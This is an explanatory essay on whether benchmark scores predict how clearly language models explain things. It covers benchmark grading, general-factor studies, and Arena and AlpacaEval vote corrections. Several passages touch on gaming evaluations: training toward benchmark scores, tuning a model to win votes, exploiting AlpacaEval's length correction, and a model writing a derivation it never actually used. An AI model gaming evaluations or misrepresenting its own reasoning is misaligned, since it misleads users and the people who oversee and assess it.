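# Do capability benchmarks measure how well a language model communicates?

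## What capability benchmarks score and what it means to communicate well

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on whether its answers or results are correct. Developers use the scores to show progress, and customers use them to choose between products. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a 2026 model, reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics problems), 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine benchmarks into a single number, its Intelligence Index, and explains how in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

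Someone who picks a model by its benchmark rank will mostly use it by reading what it writes. A programmer wants to know what a code change does before accepting it, and a patient wants to understand a test result. A correct answer does them little good if they misread it or give up halfway. So it matters whether a high rank also indicates that a model explains things clearly, briefly and in a way that suits the reader.

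Few benchmark makers claim that their scores measure how well a model communicates, but readers can easily infer it. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, observes that people take a word like "reasoning" to mean the same thing for a machine as for a person, and then assume the machine has related abilities. Most people would expect a colleague who solves hard problems to be able to talk about them. Whether the same expectation holds for language models depends first on what the benchmarks record.

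### How a benchmark scores an answer

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from dozens of subjects, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short exact answer. The organisers barred open-ended questions so that a machine could grade the answers.

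One of the public sample questions describes a random process that moves around a graph, a network of points joined by lines. The model has to choose which of five classes of graph, lettered A to E, always leads the process to settle into visiting every possible state equally often. The correct choice is D, graphs in which every point can be reached from every other and the points cannot be split into two groups with every line running between the groups.

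The prompt contains the question, the options and an instruction to reply with a labelled explanation, answer and confidence between 0% and 100%. An AI grader, which is a second language model, extracts the final answer from the response and compares that answer with the answer key. If it finds no definite answer, it records "None". Its instructions limit it to judging whether the two answers match and forbid comment on the background to the problem. The explanation is required but not scored, so a clear proof and a muddled one get the same mark if they reach the same answer.

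The last step is averaging. If *p*ᵢ is 1 when attempt *i* is correct and 0 when it is not, the score over *k* attempts is

score = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ) / *k*.

A model that answers 620 of 1,000 questions correctly, with one try at each, scores 62%. HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up, 1,000-question version of the exam, currently makes up 10% of the Intelligence Index.

Some multiple-choice tests don't use an AI grader. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Artificial Analysis scores it with a text-matching rule that searches for the word "Answer", a colon and a letter, then tries eight other patterns if that fails. The rule keeps the last match, so a model that corrects itself is marked on its final choice. The research group Epoch AI has scored the same test more strictly, giving no points for answers in the wrong format. Under that rule, an older model,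 Yi-34B-Chat, averaged 15% over 16 runs, below the 25% expected from blind guessing. The format of a reply can therefore affect its score, but only because a program has to find the letter.

Coding tests use a program check instead of an answer key. *Terminal-Bench Task Design* shows the format with a very simple task, which instructs the model to create a file called hello.txt containing the words "Hello, world!". The model responds by issuing commands on a computer. The result is the state in which it leaves the machine, so no one extracts an answer from its prose. A test script then checks the file and marks the task as solved or unsolved.

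The real tasks are far harder. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a version currently in use, has 66 of them and allows the model up to eight hours on each. Artificial Analysis runs every task three times, and a run passes only if every test passes. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to maintaining existing software. The model is given an entire codebase and a description of a problem, and must produce a patch, a set of edits that fixes the problem. The patched code must pass tests that the original code failed and still pass those it already passed, which catches patches that fix one thing and break another. The reference solutions average 107 lines of code across four files. In September 2025 the best model in that paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 43.6% of the public problems. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports 80.3% for Claude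 Fable 5 in 2026.

As models improve, benchmark makers exclude items that no longer separate them. The Terminal-Bench team dropped two tasks because every model of the latest generation solved them in all five attempts, and the HLE organisers rejected any question that leading models could already answer. This makes sense for measuring the frontier of ability, but it also removes the questions that every model gets right, where the quality of the explanation may be the main remaining difference between models.

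Some current benchmarks score more than correctness. Code can pass tests without being good: *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) cites a manual audit that cut GPT-4's solve rate on SWE-bench, a predecessor of SWE-Bench Pro, from 12.47% to 3.97%. Partly for such reasons, newer benchmarks add rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI grader applies to the work. In the Intelligence Index, tests that rely only on answer keys or program checks carry 65% of the weight, and the other 35% involves rubrics or side-by-side comparison. That 35% includes AA-Briefcase, which counts for 15% of the index. One of the three things AA-Briefcase scores is presentation, based on which of two business documents looks more professional, but it does not test whether the intended reader understands the document.

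### What communicating well means

Communication quality is how well the intended reader understands a text and can use what it says. A text can therefore be accurate, grammatical and simple but still communicate badly. .txtlab's *What Experts Say vs. What People Hear* (2026), which introduces a research project on medical communication, describes a patient going home after a stroke. The doctor's instructions on medication and warning signs are correct and reasonably clear, but the patient is wondering about going back to work, which the instructions don't cover. In early discussions with the project's researchers, stroke survivors and carers did not necessarily ask for more information; they wanted information about their own circumstances. The project has no results yet, so the case illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often language models cause it.

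Communication quality has three parts, which an example helps to distinguish. A gardener writes that her hydrangeas used to be blue but have come up pink this year, and that she would like them blue again. A good answer might be: "Your soil has become less acidic, so the plant can no longer take up the aluminium that turns its flowers blue. If you water in aluminium sulfate, which garden centres sell as hydrangea colourant, at the dose on the packet, you can expect blue flowers next year."

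Clarity is how easily and accurately a given reader can work out what a text means. Here is an unclear version of the same advice: "It has become less acidic, so it can no longer take up what turns them blue, which is aluminium, so water it in as a sulfate, which they sell as colourant, at its dose, and expect them next year." The gardener has to figure out that "it" means first the soil, then the plant, then the aluminium, even though the words are ordinary, the length is about right and nothing is missing.

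Audience calibration means fitting content, vocabulary and detail to what a particular reader knows and needs. Suppose a gardener asks what to do about her hydrangeas and gets this answer: "Hydrangea flowers show what the soil is like. In acid soil the plant can take up aluminium, a metal that turns the flowers blue. In other soils it cannot, and the flowers stay pink." This is clear and short, and would suit a school lesson, but it doesn't tell her what to do. Poorly calibrated answers are often unclear as well. An answer about the solubility of aluminium hydroxide above pH 6 might be clear to a soil chemist, but it would be both unclear to the gardener and unsuited to her needs.

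Concision means using no more words than the reader needs. The good answer would fail only on concision if it opened with two extra sentences about how popular hydrangeas are and how surprising a change of colour can be, and ended with an extra paragraph repeating the advice. The gardener would still understand everything and do the right thing, but she would have read well over a hundred words when 45 were enough.

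Concision conflicts with clarity when it is measured only by word count. The advice also fits into 14 words: "pH up, Al uptake down, hence pink. Al sulfate per label; blue next yr." That is less than a third of the length of the good answer, but most gardeners would take longer to understand it, if they understood it at all, because it abbreviates terms and omits the words that link cause to effect. A colleague of the soil chemist could read the note at a glance, so how many words are too few depends on the reader. A measure that rewards short answers will penalize padding, but it will also reward this kind of compression.

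Communication quality concerns what the reader gets from a text. It is different from what researchers usually call faithfulness, which is whether a model truthfully reports how it reached its answer. Suppose a model recognises an exam question from its training data, recalls the answer, and then writes out a neat derivation that it never used. The derivation misrepresents the model's process, but a student may still learn a great deal from it. A faithful record might instead be pages of false starts and private shorthand, of no use to the student. Faithfulness is important to people who monitor AI systems for safety, and measuring it requires other experiments, such as altering the input to see whether the stated reasons change along with the answer.

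### Construct validity

Psychologists call an ability that no one can observe directly, such as reasoning, a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people say it measures. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies the idea to AI. He argues that users care whether a system can do mathematics rather than how it scores on a particular benchmark, because they may want it to file their taxes, price their insurance or teach their children. Teaching children takes more than the right answers that a mathematics score records. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review by Andrew Bean and colleagues of 445 articles from leading conferences, warns that when construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

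Researchers disagree about what makes a test valid, and Freiesleben compares three accounts. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed the oldest in 1955. They held that a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs, and that a test is valid if its scores vary with other measurements as those relations predict. For Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, validity depends on whether the evidence supports the way people interpret and use a score. For Denny Borsboom, the ability has to exist, and differences in it have to cause differences in the score. Freiesleben prefers the first account for language models because it gives researchers something to check without committing them to the existence of a faculty of reasoning inside the machine. The second is closer to the practical problem of a person choosing a model, who needs to know whether a high rank is good evidence that the model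 will explain things well to them.

On Borsboom's account, a test like HLE does not measure communication, because making a model's explanations twice as clear without changing its final answers would not change its score. Freiesleben also describes construct underrepresentation, where a test leaves out relevant parts of an ability. As a test of communication, HLE leaves out nearly all of the ability, including the reader. This is not a flaw in the exam, since nobody designed it to test communication.

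A test can still predict something it doesn't directly measure, a property called criterion validity. For example, a written driving-theory exam might predict accidents quite well although nobody drives during it. If the models that answer the most questions correctly also explain best, a buyer can use the rank as a rough guide to how well a model explains, even though no benchmark item scores the explanation. Only data on many models can show whether this is the case. There are reasons to doubt that accuracy and good explanation must go together, including how developers train the models.

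### Two kinds of training

Human-feedback training is reinforcement learning that rewards outputs people are likely to prefer. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and changes so that high-reward outputs become more probable. To produce the rewards, developers have people choose between two answers to the same prompt, then use many such choices to train a separate reward model that assigns each answer a number *r*. A common version assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))), so equal rewards mean even odds, and a large gap means the person will almost certainly prefer the answer with the higher reward. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. Wording, length, tone and layout can all influence people's choices, and therefore the reward. But the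 reward tracks which answer people like, and they may like an answer they have not understood.

In verifiable-reward training, a form of reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem with a known solution, and a program checks each attempt and rewards correct results, such as the right number or working code. This is almost the same procedure as scoring a benchmark, and the same tasks can be used for both. Deng and colleagues mention earlier work that used SWE-bench-style tasks for training as well as evaluation. When the program checks only the final result, the reward doesn't directly encourage readable text around it. Developers often add other kinds of rewards, so the effect on the prose should be measured in the text itself.

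## Whether correct-answer scores predict communication skill across models

Like Humanity's Last Exam, any benchmark that scores only the final answer gives a clear response and a muddled one the same mark if their answers match. To put this exactly, let *y* be everything a model writes in reply to a question, *e*(*y*) the answer that the grader extracts from it, and *a* the answer in the key. The score is

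*s*(*y*) = 1 if *e*(*y*) = *a*, and 0 otherwise.

The response affects the score only through *e*(*y*). So if *e*(*y*₁) = *e*(*y*₂), then *s*(*y*₁) = *s*(*y*₂), whatever else is in the two texts.

Here is an example of a multiple-choice question. One person in 100 has an illness. A test for it comes back positive for 90% of people who have the illness and 9% of people who don't. How likely is it that someone who tests positive is ill? The options are (A) 90%, (B) 81%, (C) 9% and (D) 1%.

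Two models answer a multiple-choice question about how likely a person who tests positive is to have an illness. One writes: "Imagine 1,000 people. Ten have the illness, and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 who don't have it, about 89 test positive too. So only 9 of the 98 positive results come from people who are ill, which is about 9%. Answer: C." The other writes: "Post. = sens × prev over marginal, .009/(.009+.0891), FP mass swamps, A is the inverse fallacy, .0917. Answer: C." Both score 1 because the benchmark grades only the final answer. A patient could follow the first explanation but would learn only the letter of the answer from the second.

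Two models that give the same answer to every question on a benchmark get the same score, even if one always writes like the first response and the other like the second.

The strongest reply to this argument is that the scores may still have criterion validity, as a driving-theory exam can. They might predict communication quality if some general ability, *g*, improves both. Suppose *g* is all that the two have in common. Then, across models,

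*r*(score, communication) = *r*(score, *g*) × *r*(communication, *g*),

where *r* is a correlation: 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. If the score correlates with *g* at 0.9 and communication correlates with *g* at 0.8, the score correlates with communication at 0.72, which would make it a useful guide. If communication correlates with *g* at only 0.2, the result is 0.18, and the score is nearly useless for this purpose. The reply therefore needs two things to be true: that there is a general ability behind benchmark scores, and that communication depends heavily on it.

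### The general factor

There is a lot of evidence that models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI compared model rankings across benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation was only slightly higher for benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests (0.79), than for benchmarks of different types (0.68).

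Correlations like these suggest a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for most differences between models across many benchmarks. A common way to look for one is principal component analysis, which combines the benchmark scores into a weighted sum, with the weights chosen so that the sum varies as much as possible from model to model. If ten benchmarks all correlated with one another at 0.73, the first such sum would account for (1 + 9 × 0.73) / 10, or 76%, of the variation in the scores, compared with 10% if they were uncorrelated. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor, found with a similar method, accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the usual share in tests of human intelligence at 40–60%.

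Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what variation remains in benchmark scores after the general factor is removed. It uses scores from the 39 benchmarks combined in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component, the general factor, explains about half the variance. Its weights are all positive, so a model that scores high on it tends to do well on all the benchmarks. The second component is much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The remaining components were no larger than random noise would produce.

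Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Communication would improve along with everything else in the deep world, but in the contingent world it would improve only if developers worked on it. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at mathematics.

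Part of the general factor may just be size, because models with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) tend to do better at most things. Kearns tested 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 once he removed the part of each score that size predicts. A standard factor analysis found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the subtasks shared. He then fitted a statistical model in which size affects several abilities, the abilities affect scores along an S-shaped curve, and every subtask has its own measurement error. This gave three main factors instead of one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first mostly involves counting and parsing, the second intuitions about meaning, such as spotting sarcasm, and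 the third keeping track of many steps.

Kearns concludes that the single general factor was an illusion and mostly reflected model size, but his own results make this less certain. A version of his statistical model with the S-shaped curve but no size term produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve may explain most of it. His model also predicted scores on unseen subtasks somewhat better than an earlier method, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

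Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analyzed more than 4,000 models from the same public leaderboard and reached a different conclusion. They compared six possible structures and preferred one in which each score combines a general factor with something specific to the benchmark. The general factor was strongly related to model size, but they consider it real, and it stayed stable when they changed which questions they included. The two studies disagree about whether to call the general factor an ability, but they agree that large models beat small ones on most tests, which is enough to support some version of the reply.

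### What the benchmark data leave out

The second requirement, that communication depends heavily on *g*, is much harder to check with these data, because they contain almost no communication and a factor analysis can't find a dimension that none of its inputs measure. In Kearns's data, the software took the letter a model gave the highest probability as its choice, so the models didn't write answers. The Epoch AI index includes only benchmarks with scores between 0 and 1, which leaves out tests such as WebDev Arena, where people vote on which of two models built the better web page.

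*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, shows how much the results depend on which benchmarks are included. It uses the results of 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions in total. Six of the benchmarks were meant to test general reasoning and ten to test safety. For each question, the method estimates its difficulty and how well it separates strong models from weak ones on each of several abilities. The method used no information about which benchmark belonged to which group, but it found two main dimensions, which matched reasoning and safety.

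Six of the safety benchmarks, most of which test whether a model goes along with harmful requests, correlated strongly with the safety dimension (0.84 to 0.91, ignoring the sign) but much less strongly with reasoning (−0.16 to 0.40). The six reasoning benchmarks alone would have given little or no evidence of a safety dimension. Ai2 itself notes that a different mix of benchmarks could reveal different abilities.

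These data leave out communication, so nobody can tell from them whether it is mostly separate from reasoning, like those safety tests, or correlated with it, like BBQ. BBQ is a test of social bias that people usually group with safety, but its scores correlated with reasoning at 0.85.

IFEval, in which a program checks whether a response obeys instructions such as a word limit, is probably the closest thing to a communication test in these datasets. In the Ai2 analysis, IFEval scores correlated with general reasoning at 0.72, which gives some support to the idea that correct-answer scores predict communication skill. But Hardy and colleagues separated the part of the IFEval score that the general factor explains from the part specific to IFEval. The specific part didn't grow with model size and depended almost entirely on tuning, especially on whether developers had trained the model further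 on examples of instructions and good responses. Keeping to a word limit is very different from making oneself understood, but if explaining things well depends on tuning in a similar way, two models with equal general ability could differ a lot in how well they do it.

### Comparisons with votes and language tasks

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) compared models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with their results on LMArena, a website that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. The ARC-AGI tests are sets of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. The patterns differed markedly, and a model with a higher ARC-AGI score did not necessarily do better on LMArena. The researchers conclude that tests of "intelligence" have a limited correlation with human preference, but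 they show this with a plot and don't calculate a correlation, so it is hard to say how limited it is. ARC-AGI is also a narrow test, and a broad average of many benchmarks might match human preference better.

Correct-answer scores seem to predict communication skill across models. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks into a measure of model quality, in order to track how fast AI prices were falling. Across 69 models, this measure correlated with LMArena rank at 0.70, which is fairly strong and is the best figure available here in support of that view. The measure correlated more strongly with Epoch AI's index, at 0.93, but both are made from benchmark scores, often the same ones.

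But votes also depend on correctness, tone and layout. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examines layout using 127,092 comparisons between 116 models on Compar:IA, a French voting site. Adjusting the rankings for formatting lowered their estimated correlation with all seven capability benchmarks in the comparison. One possible reason is that high-scoring models also tend to format their answers in ways that voters like. If so, some of the agreement between votes and benchmark scores comes from style, and 0.70 can't be read as the correlation between capability and being understood.

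Direct comparisons with human ratings can also include too few models to be conclusive. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) describes a large set of human judgements, but of only four models, all from the Llama 2 Chat family. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so two unrelated measures would put them in the same order about 4% of the time.

Another approach is to test whether benchmarks predict other language skills. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 23 open-weight models from six families on commonsense benchmarks, with tasks such as choosing a sensible ending for an everyday story. They then tested the same models on eight other tasks, several of which need understanding that a good explainer also needs. One was about indirect requests, where "It's cold in here" might mean "Please close the window". Another, False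 Beliefs, tested whether a model could follow what a character wrongly believes.

The correlations were inconsistent across tasks. One commonsense benchmark, WinoGrande, correlated with False Beliefs at 0.88. For indirect requests, no positive correlation remained significant after correction for the number of tests. For implicature, which is what a speaker suggests without saying it, some significant correlations were negative. After controlling for model size, model family and scores on three benchmarks of other kinds, none of the correlations between the commonsense benchmarks and the eight tasks was statistically significant.

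This is weak evidence that the commonsense scores reflected nothing but general capability, because the study had little power to find anything else. With these controls and only 23 models, a remaining correlation would, by a rough calculation, have to be about 0.5 to reach significance even before correcting for the number of tests, so Gevers and Daelemans could easily have missed a moderate one. Their other main test was more favourable to the commonsense scores. They fitted a prediction rule to five of the model families and used it on the sixth. For False Beliefs, size and the control benchmarks alone did worse than guessing the average for every model, while adding commonsense scores explained 48% of the variance in accuracy. Adding them brought a similar gain for TRIP, a task about physical events, and mixed or no gains for most of the other tasks.

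So some specific information does carry over, but only to certain tasks. This was a fairly easy case, since both sets of tests were multiple-choice and scored from the probabilities a model gave to the options. Writing an explanation for a particular person is less like a commonsense benchmark than any of these tasks are.

### Comparing the best models with one another

A correlation such as Zhu's 0.70 describes a group that includes both weak and strong models. Someone choosing a model usually compares a few of the best, whose scores are close together. Within such a group, the same underlying relationship gives a lower correlation, an effect called range restriction.

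To see how it works, put benchmark score *X* and communication quality *C* on scales where each has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 across all models. If they correlate at *r*, then

*C* = *rX* + *ε*,

where *ε* is everything about communication that the score doesn't predict, with variance 1 − *r*². Now keep only the top models, and let *u* be the standard deviation of their scores. If *u* = 0.5, their scores spread half as widely as those of all models. The predictable part of *C* now has variance *r*²*u*², but *ε* varies as much as before. Dividing the covariance of *X* and *C*, which is *ru*², by their two standard deviations gives the correlation among the top models:

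*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

With *r* = 0.70 and *u* = 0.5, the numerator is 0.35 and the denominator is √0.6325, or about 0.795, so *r*′ is about 0.44. The table gives other cases.

| Correlation across all models | Among models with half the spread | Among models with a quarter of the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.70 means that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen models communicates better about three-quarters of the time. At a correlation of 0.44, the figure is a little under two-thirds, and at 0.24 it is about 58%, not much better than chance.

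The formula assumes that among the top-scoring models, the relationship has the same slope and communication skill varies just as much around it. Either assumption could be false. For example, if every leading developer worked hard on good writing, their models might differ less in the part of communication skill that scores don't predict, and the correlation would fall less than the table suggests.

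Epoch AI notes that the correlations it finds between benchmarks depend heavily on the range of models tested. The results for METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on nearly any test. Fiction.liveBench only covers models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

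When Krakauer removed the effect of release date for 19 models on five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. That is still a strong general factor, so newer models being better at everything explains only part of it. He also analyzed three generations of models separately on four benchmarks and found shares of 92%, 80% and 64%, with the lowest in the generation that began with reasoning models in late 2024. The general factor seems to be weakening, but the three groups had only eight, seven and four models, and Krakauer accepts that the last is too small to confirm this.

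Noise also affects a ranking most at the top. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard average, the two rankings correlated at 0.86 overall, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. Only one of the models in the top 1%, a group of at least 40, stayed in that group. If a leaderboard's highest places are that unreliable a guide to general ability, they are probably even less reliable for a skill the leaderboard doesn't measure.

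### Training towards the score

Developers know which benchmarks people watch and can train for them. When verifiable-reward training checks only the final answer, it rewards the two responses about the medical test equally, so enough of it could raise a model's score substantially without changing how well the model explains things.

When some developers train on benchmark-like tasks more than others, scores begin to differ for reasons unrelated to communication. In the example above, the correlation among the top models was 0.44. Suppose this uneven training increases the variance of their scores by half. The correlation then falls to 0.44 / √1.5, or about 0.36, even though the models' explanations are no worse.

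How much this happens in practice is uncertain. Epoch AI says that its index may overestimate models whose developers optimise for particular benchmarks. Zhu tested nine of the main benchmarks in his scale and found that six behaved differently for older and newer models, which is consistent with test questions having leaked into training data. But leaving out those six hardly changed the order of the models, and the rankings with and without them correlated at 0.998. This suggests that inflated scores don't greatly change the overall order of hundreds of models, although a few of the leading models could swap places with little effect on the correlation.

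Correct-answer scores would predict communication skill even less well if training for them also made explanations worse. Some evidence suggests that tuning can help one ability and harm another. Hardy and colleagues found that tuning that improved the IFEval-specific part of the scores was associated with lower results on the part specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. They suggest a trade-off between following instructions and more flexible reasoning, but they did not measure how readable the models' writing was.

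Developers can also train models directly to explain things well, for example with human-feedback training. If the companies with the highest benchmark scores also spend the most on this training, benchmark rank will correlate with communication quality even if answering correctly and communicating well are entirely separate abilities. This is Epoch AI's contingent world, and the correlation would last only as long as the same companies kept paying for both.

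## Preference votes, rubrics and AI graders

Some evaluations judge the whole response, so a clear explanation can score higher than a muddled one that reaches the same answer. People vote for one of two responses, or a grader, often another language model, checks a response against a rubric. These judgements can reflect communication quality, but people can approve of a text without understanding it. A patient who reads two explanations of her positive test result may prefer the friendlier one and still believe that she is 90% likely to be ill, when the true figure is about 9%. Her vote would record only her preference, so evaluators would have to ask her how likely she is to be ill to detect the misunderstanding.

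### How votes become a ranking

On LMArena, now called Arena, a user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for one of the answers. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names after the vote, and votes count towards the official ranking only if the user didn't know the names. Unlike a benchmark grader, the voter usually wrote the question, so they are the answer's intended reader. A correct answer can lose if it doesn't address what the user wanted to know.

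Arena ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that developers often use to turn people's choices into rewards for training. Each model has a strength *a*, and

logit P(A beats B) = *a*(A) − *a*(B),

where logit *p* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) is the logarithm of the odds. A gap of 0.5 gives the stronger model 62% of the votes, and a gap of 1 gives it 73%. The software looks for the set of strengths that makes the actual votes most probable. This takes the quality of opponents into account, so beating strong models raises a model's strength more than beating weak ones.

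The strength combines everything that affects votes, including correctness, clarity, tone and length. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking based on votes from users of the company's chat application. Answers 2,000 tokens longer than the competing answer (a token is a word or part of a word) won 67% of the time, while answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. The longer answers may have contained details that people needed, but a longer explanation can also make readers more confident in an answer without helping them understand it. These two effects can't be distinguished from a vote.

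Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may associate waiting with careful work, but acknowledges that another difference between the models could explain the preference. Waiting doesn't make a text clearer, so if the effect is real, users can prefer an answer without understanding it any better.

The same data include votes comparing Claude models with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering. Extended thinking helped on difficult prompts but made little difference on easier ones, and most prompts needed no more than a high-school or undergraduate education. So an ability that matters a lot on hard benchmarks may hardly affect everyday votes. About 89% of the voters had a college degree, so the ranking is weak evidence about how well a model explains things to people with less education.

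### Adjusting votes for style

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that was then running the site, introduced a correction called style control. It adds a term to the formula:

logit P(A beats B) = *a*(A) − *a*(B) + *c* · (style difference).

The software estimates *c* from the votes along with the strengths. In practice there are four such terms, for the length of an answer and its numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. LMSYS divides each difference by the total for both answers, so a gap of 20 tokens comes to about 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS then puts the four features on a common scale so that their coefficients can be compared.

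| Feature | Coefficient with all four features | With formatting only | With length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

Length has by far the largest effect. If one unit on the common scale is one standard deviation, as is usual, a model wins about 56% of the time when its answer is one unit longer than an equally strong rival's. An extra unit of lists raises its chances only to about 51%. The coefficients for formatting are larger when length is left out, probably because long answers tend to contain more formatting, so these coefficients include some of the effect of length.

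These effects are small in a single vote, but they changed the ranking considerably. With all four adjustments, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. A version of GPT-4o stayed first.

Tone also affects votes. In 2025, Arena extended the method to adjust for the number of emojis and for each response's tone, as rated by an AI classifier. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After this adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena as saying that Meta had customised this version of Maverick to optimise for human preference. Developers can train for votes just as they can train for benchmarks, and making a model more cheerful may be an easier way to win votes than making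 it explain things better.

Arena still uses the Bradley–Terry model with style control, but it varies the details by setting, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In August 2025 it returned to the plain Bradley–Terry model for its search leaderboard, because style affected votes there differently than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 it began correcting votes from one type of session for users' tendency to favour the answer on the left and to favour models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

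In June 2026 Arena also launched a leaderboard for agents that records what users do, such as downloading a file, expressing disapproval or trying again. This comes closer than votes to measuring whether people can use a model's output, although someone can still download a report and misread it.

### What a length correction removes

A few months before LMSYS introduced style control, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) made a similar correction to AlpacaEval, a test that uses an AI grader instead of voters. A model responds to 805 instructions, and a version of GPT-4 compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model. The score is the model's win rate. Asking a model to write more could raise that rate substantially. The baseline model itself won 22.9% of comparisons against its own normal responses when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told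 to give as much detail as possible.

The correction fits a formula with three terms, for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction:

logit P(model beats baseline) = model + *φ* · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction.

The tanh function levels off, so going from very long to extremely long adds little. The researchers then set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate, which narrowed the range between the concise and detailed versions to 41.9–51.6%.

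Across 38 models, the correction also raised the correlation between the AI grader's scores and the rankings from human votes from 0.94 to 0.98. The human rankings had no style control at the time, so this suggests that the AI grader was biased toward length even more than people were. But Dubois and colleagues were still trying to predict votes, which measure approval.

The corrected win rate estimates how often a model would win if its responses were as long as the baseline's, but a reader needs a response that is long enough for their purpose. This table illustrates the difference using the length coefficient of 0.249 from LMSYS and invented votes on four hypothetical models, each competing against the same rival.

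| The model's answers, compared with the rival's | Share of votes | Share after removing length |
|---|---|---|
| One unit longer, adding a step that readers need | 56% | 50% |
| One unit longer, adding padding | 56% | 50% |
| One unit shorter, with nothing missing | 50% | 56% |
| One unit shorter, leaving out a step that readers need | 44% | 50% |

The length correction rewards a model for giving shorter answers without losing anything, as a measure of concision should. But because its formula includes only the number of tokens, it treats a useful extra step the same as padding and reduces the penalty for leaving out a necessary one.

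A model that judges length well loses credit only if its answers are consistently longer than its rivals'. If it writes more than they do when readers need detail and less when they don't, the adjustments roughly cancel out.

Dubois and colleagues also showed how a model could exploit the correction. They cut most of GPT-4's responses to a few characters, keeping intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. This system's ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but its length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. A safeguard in the final version of the correction lowered that to 12.2%. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) adds that the estimate may be wrong for a model that rarely writes both short and long responses, since the formula then has little evidence of how length affects the model's chances of winning.

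### Rubrics

A rubric can reward a useful extra step directly by listing it as a criterion. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI introduced in 2025. It consists of 5,000 conversations about health, and *Medmarks* (2026) puts the number of criteria at 48,562. Physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation and gave each one between −10 and +10 points. An AI grader decides which criteria a response meets, and the score for a case is

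score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points.

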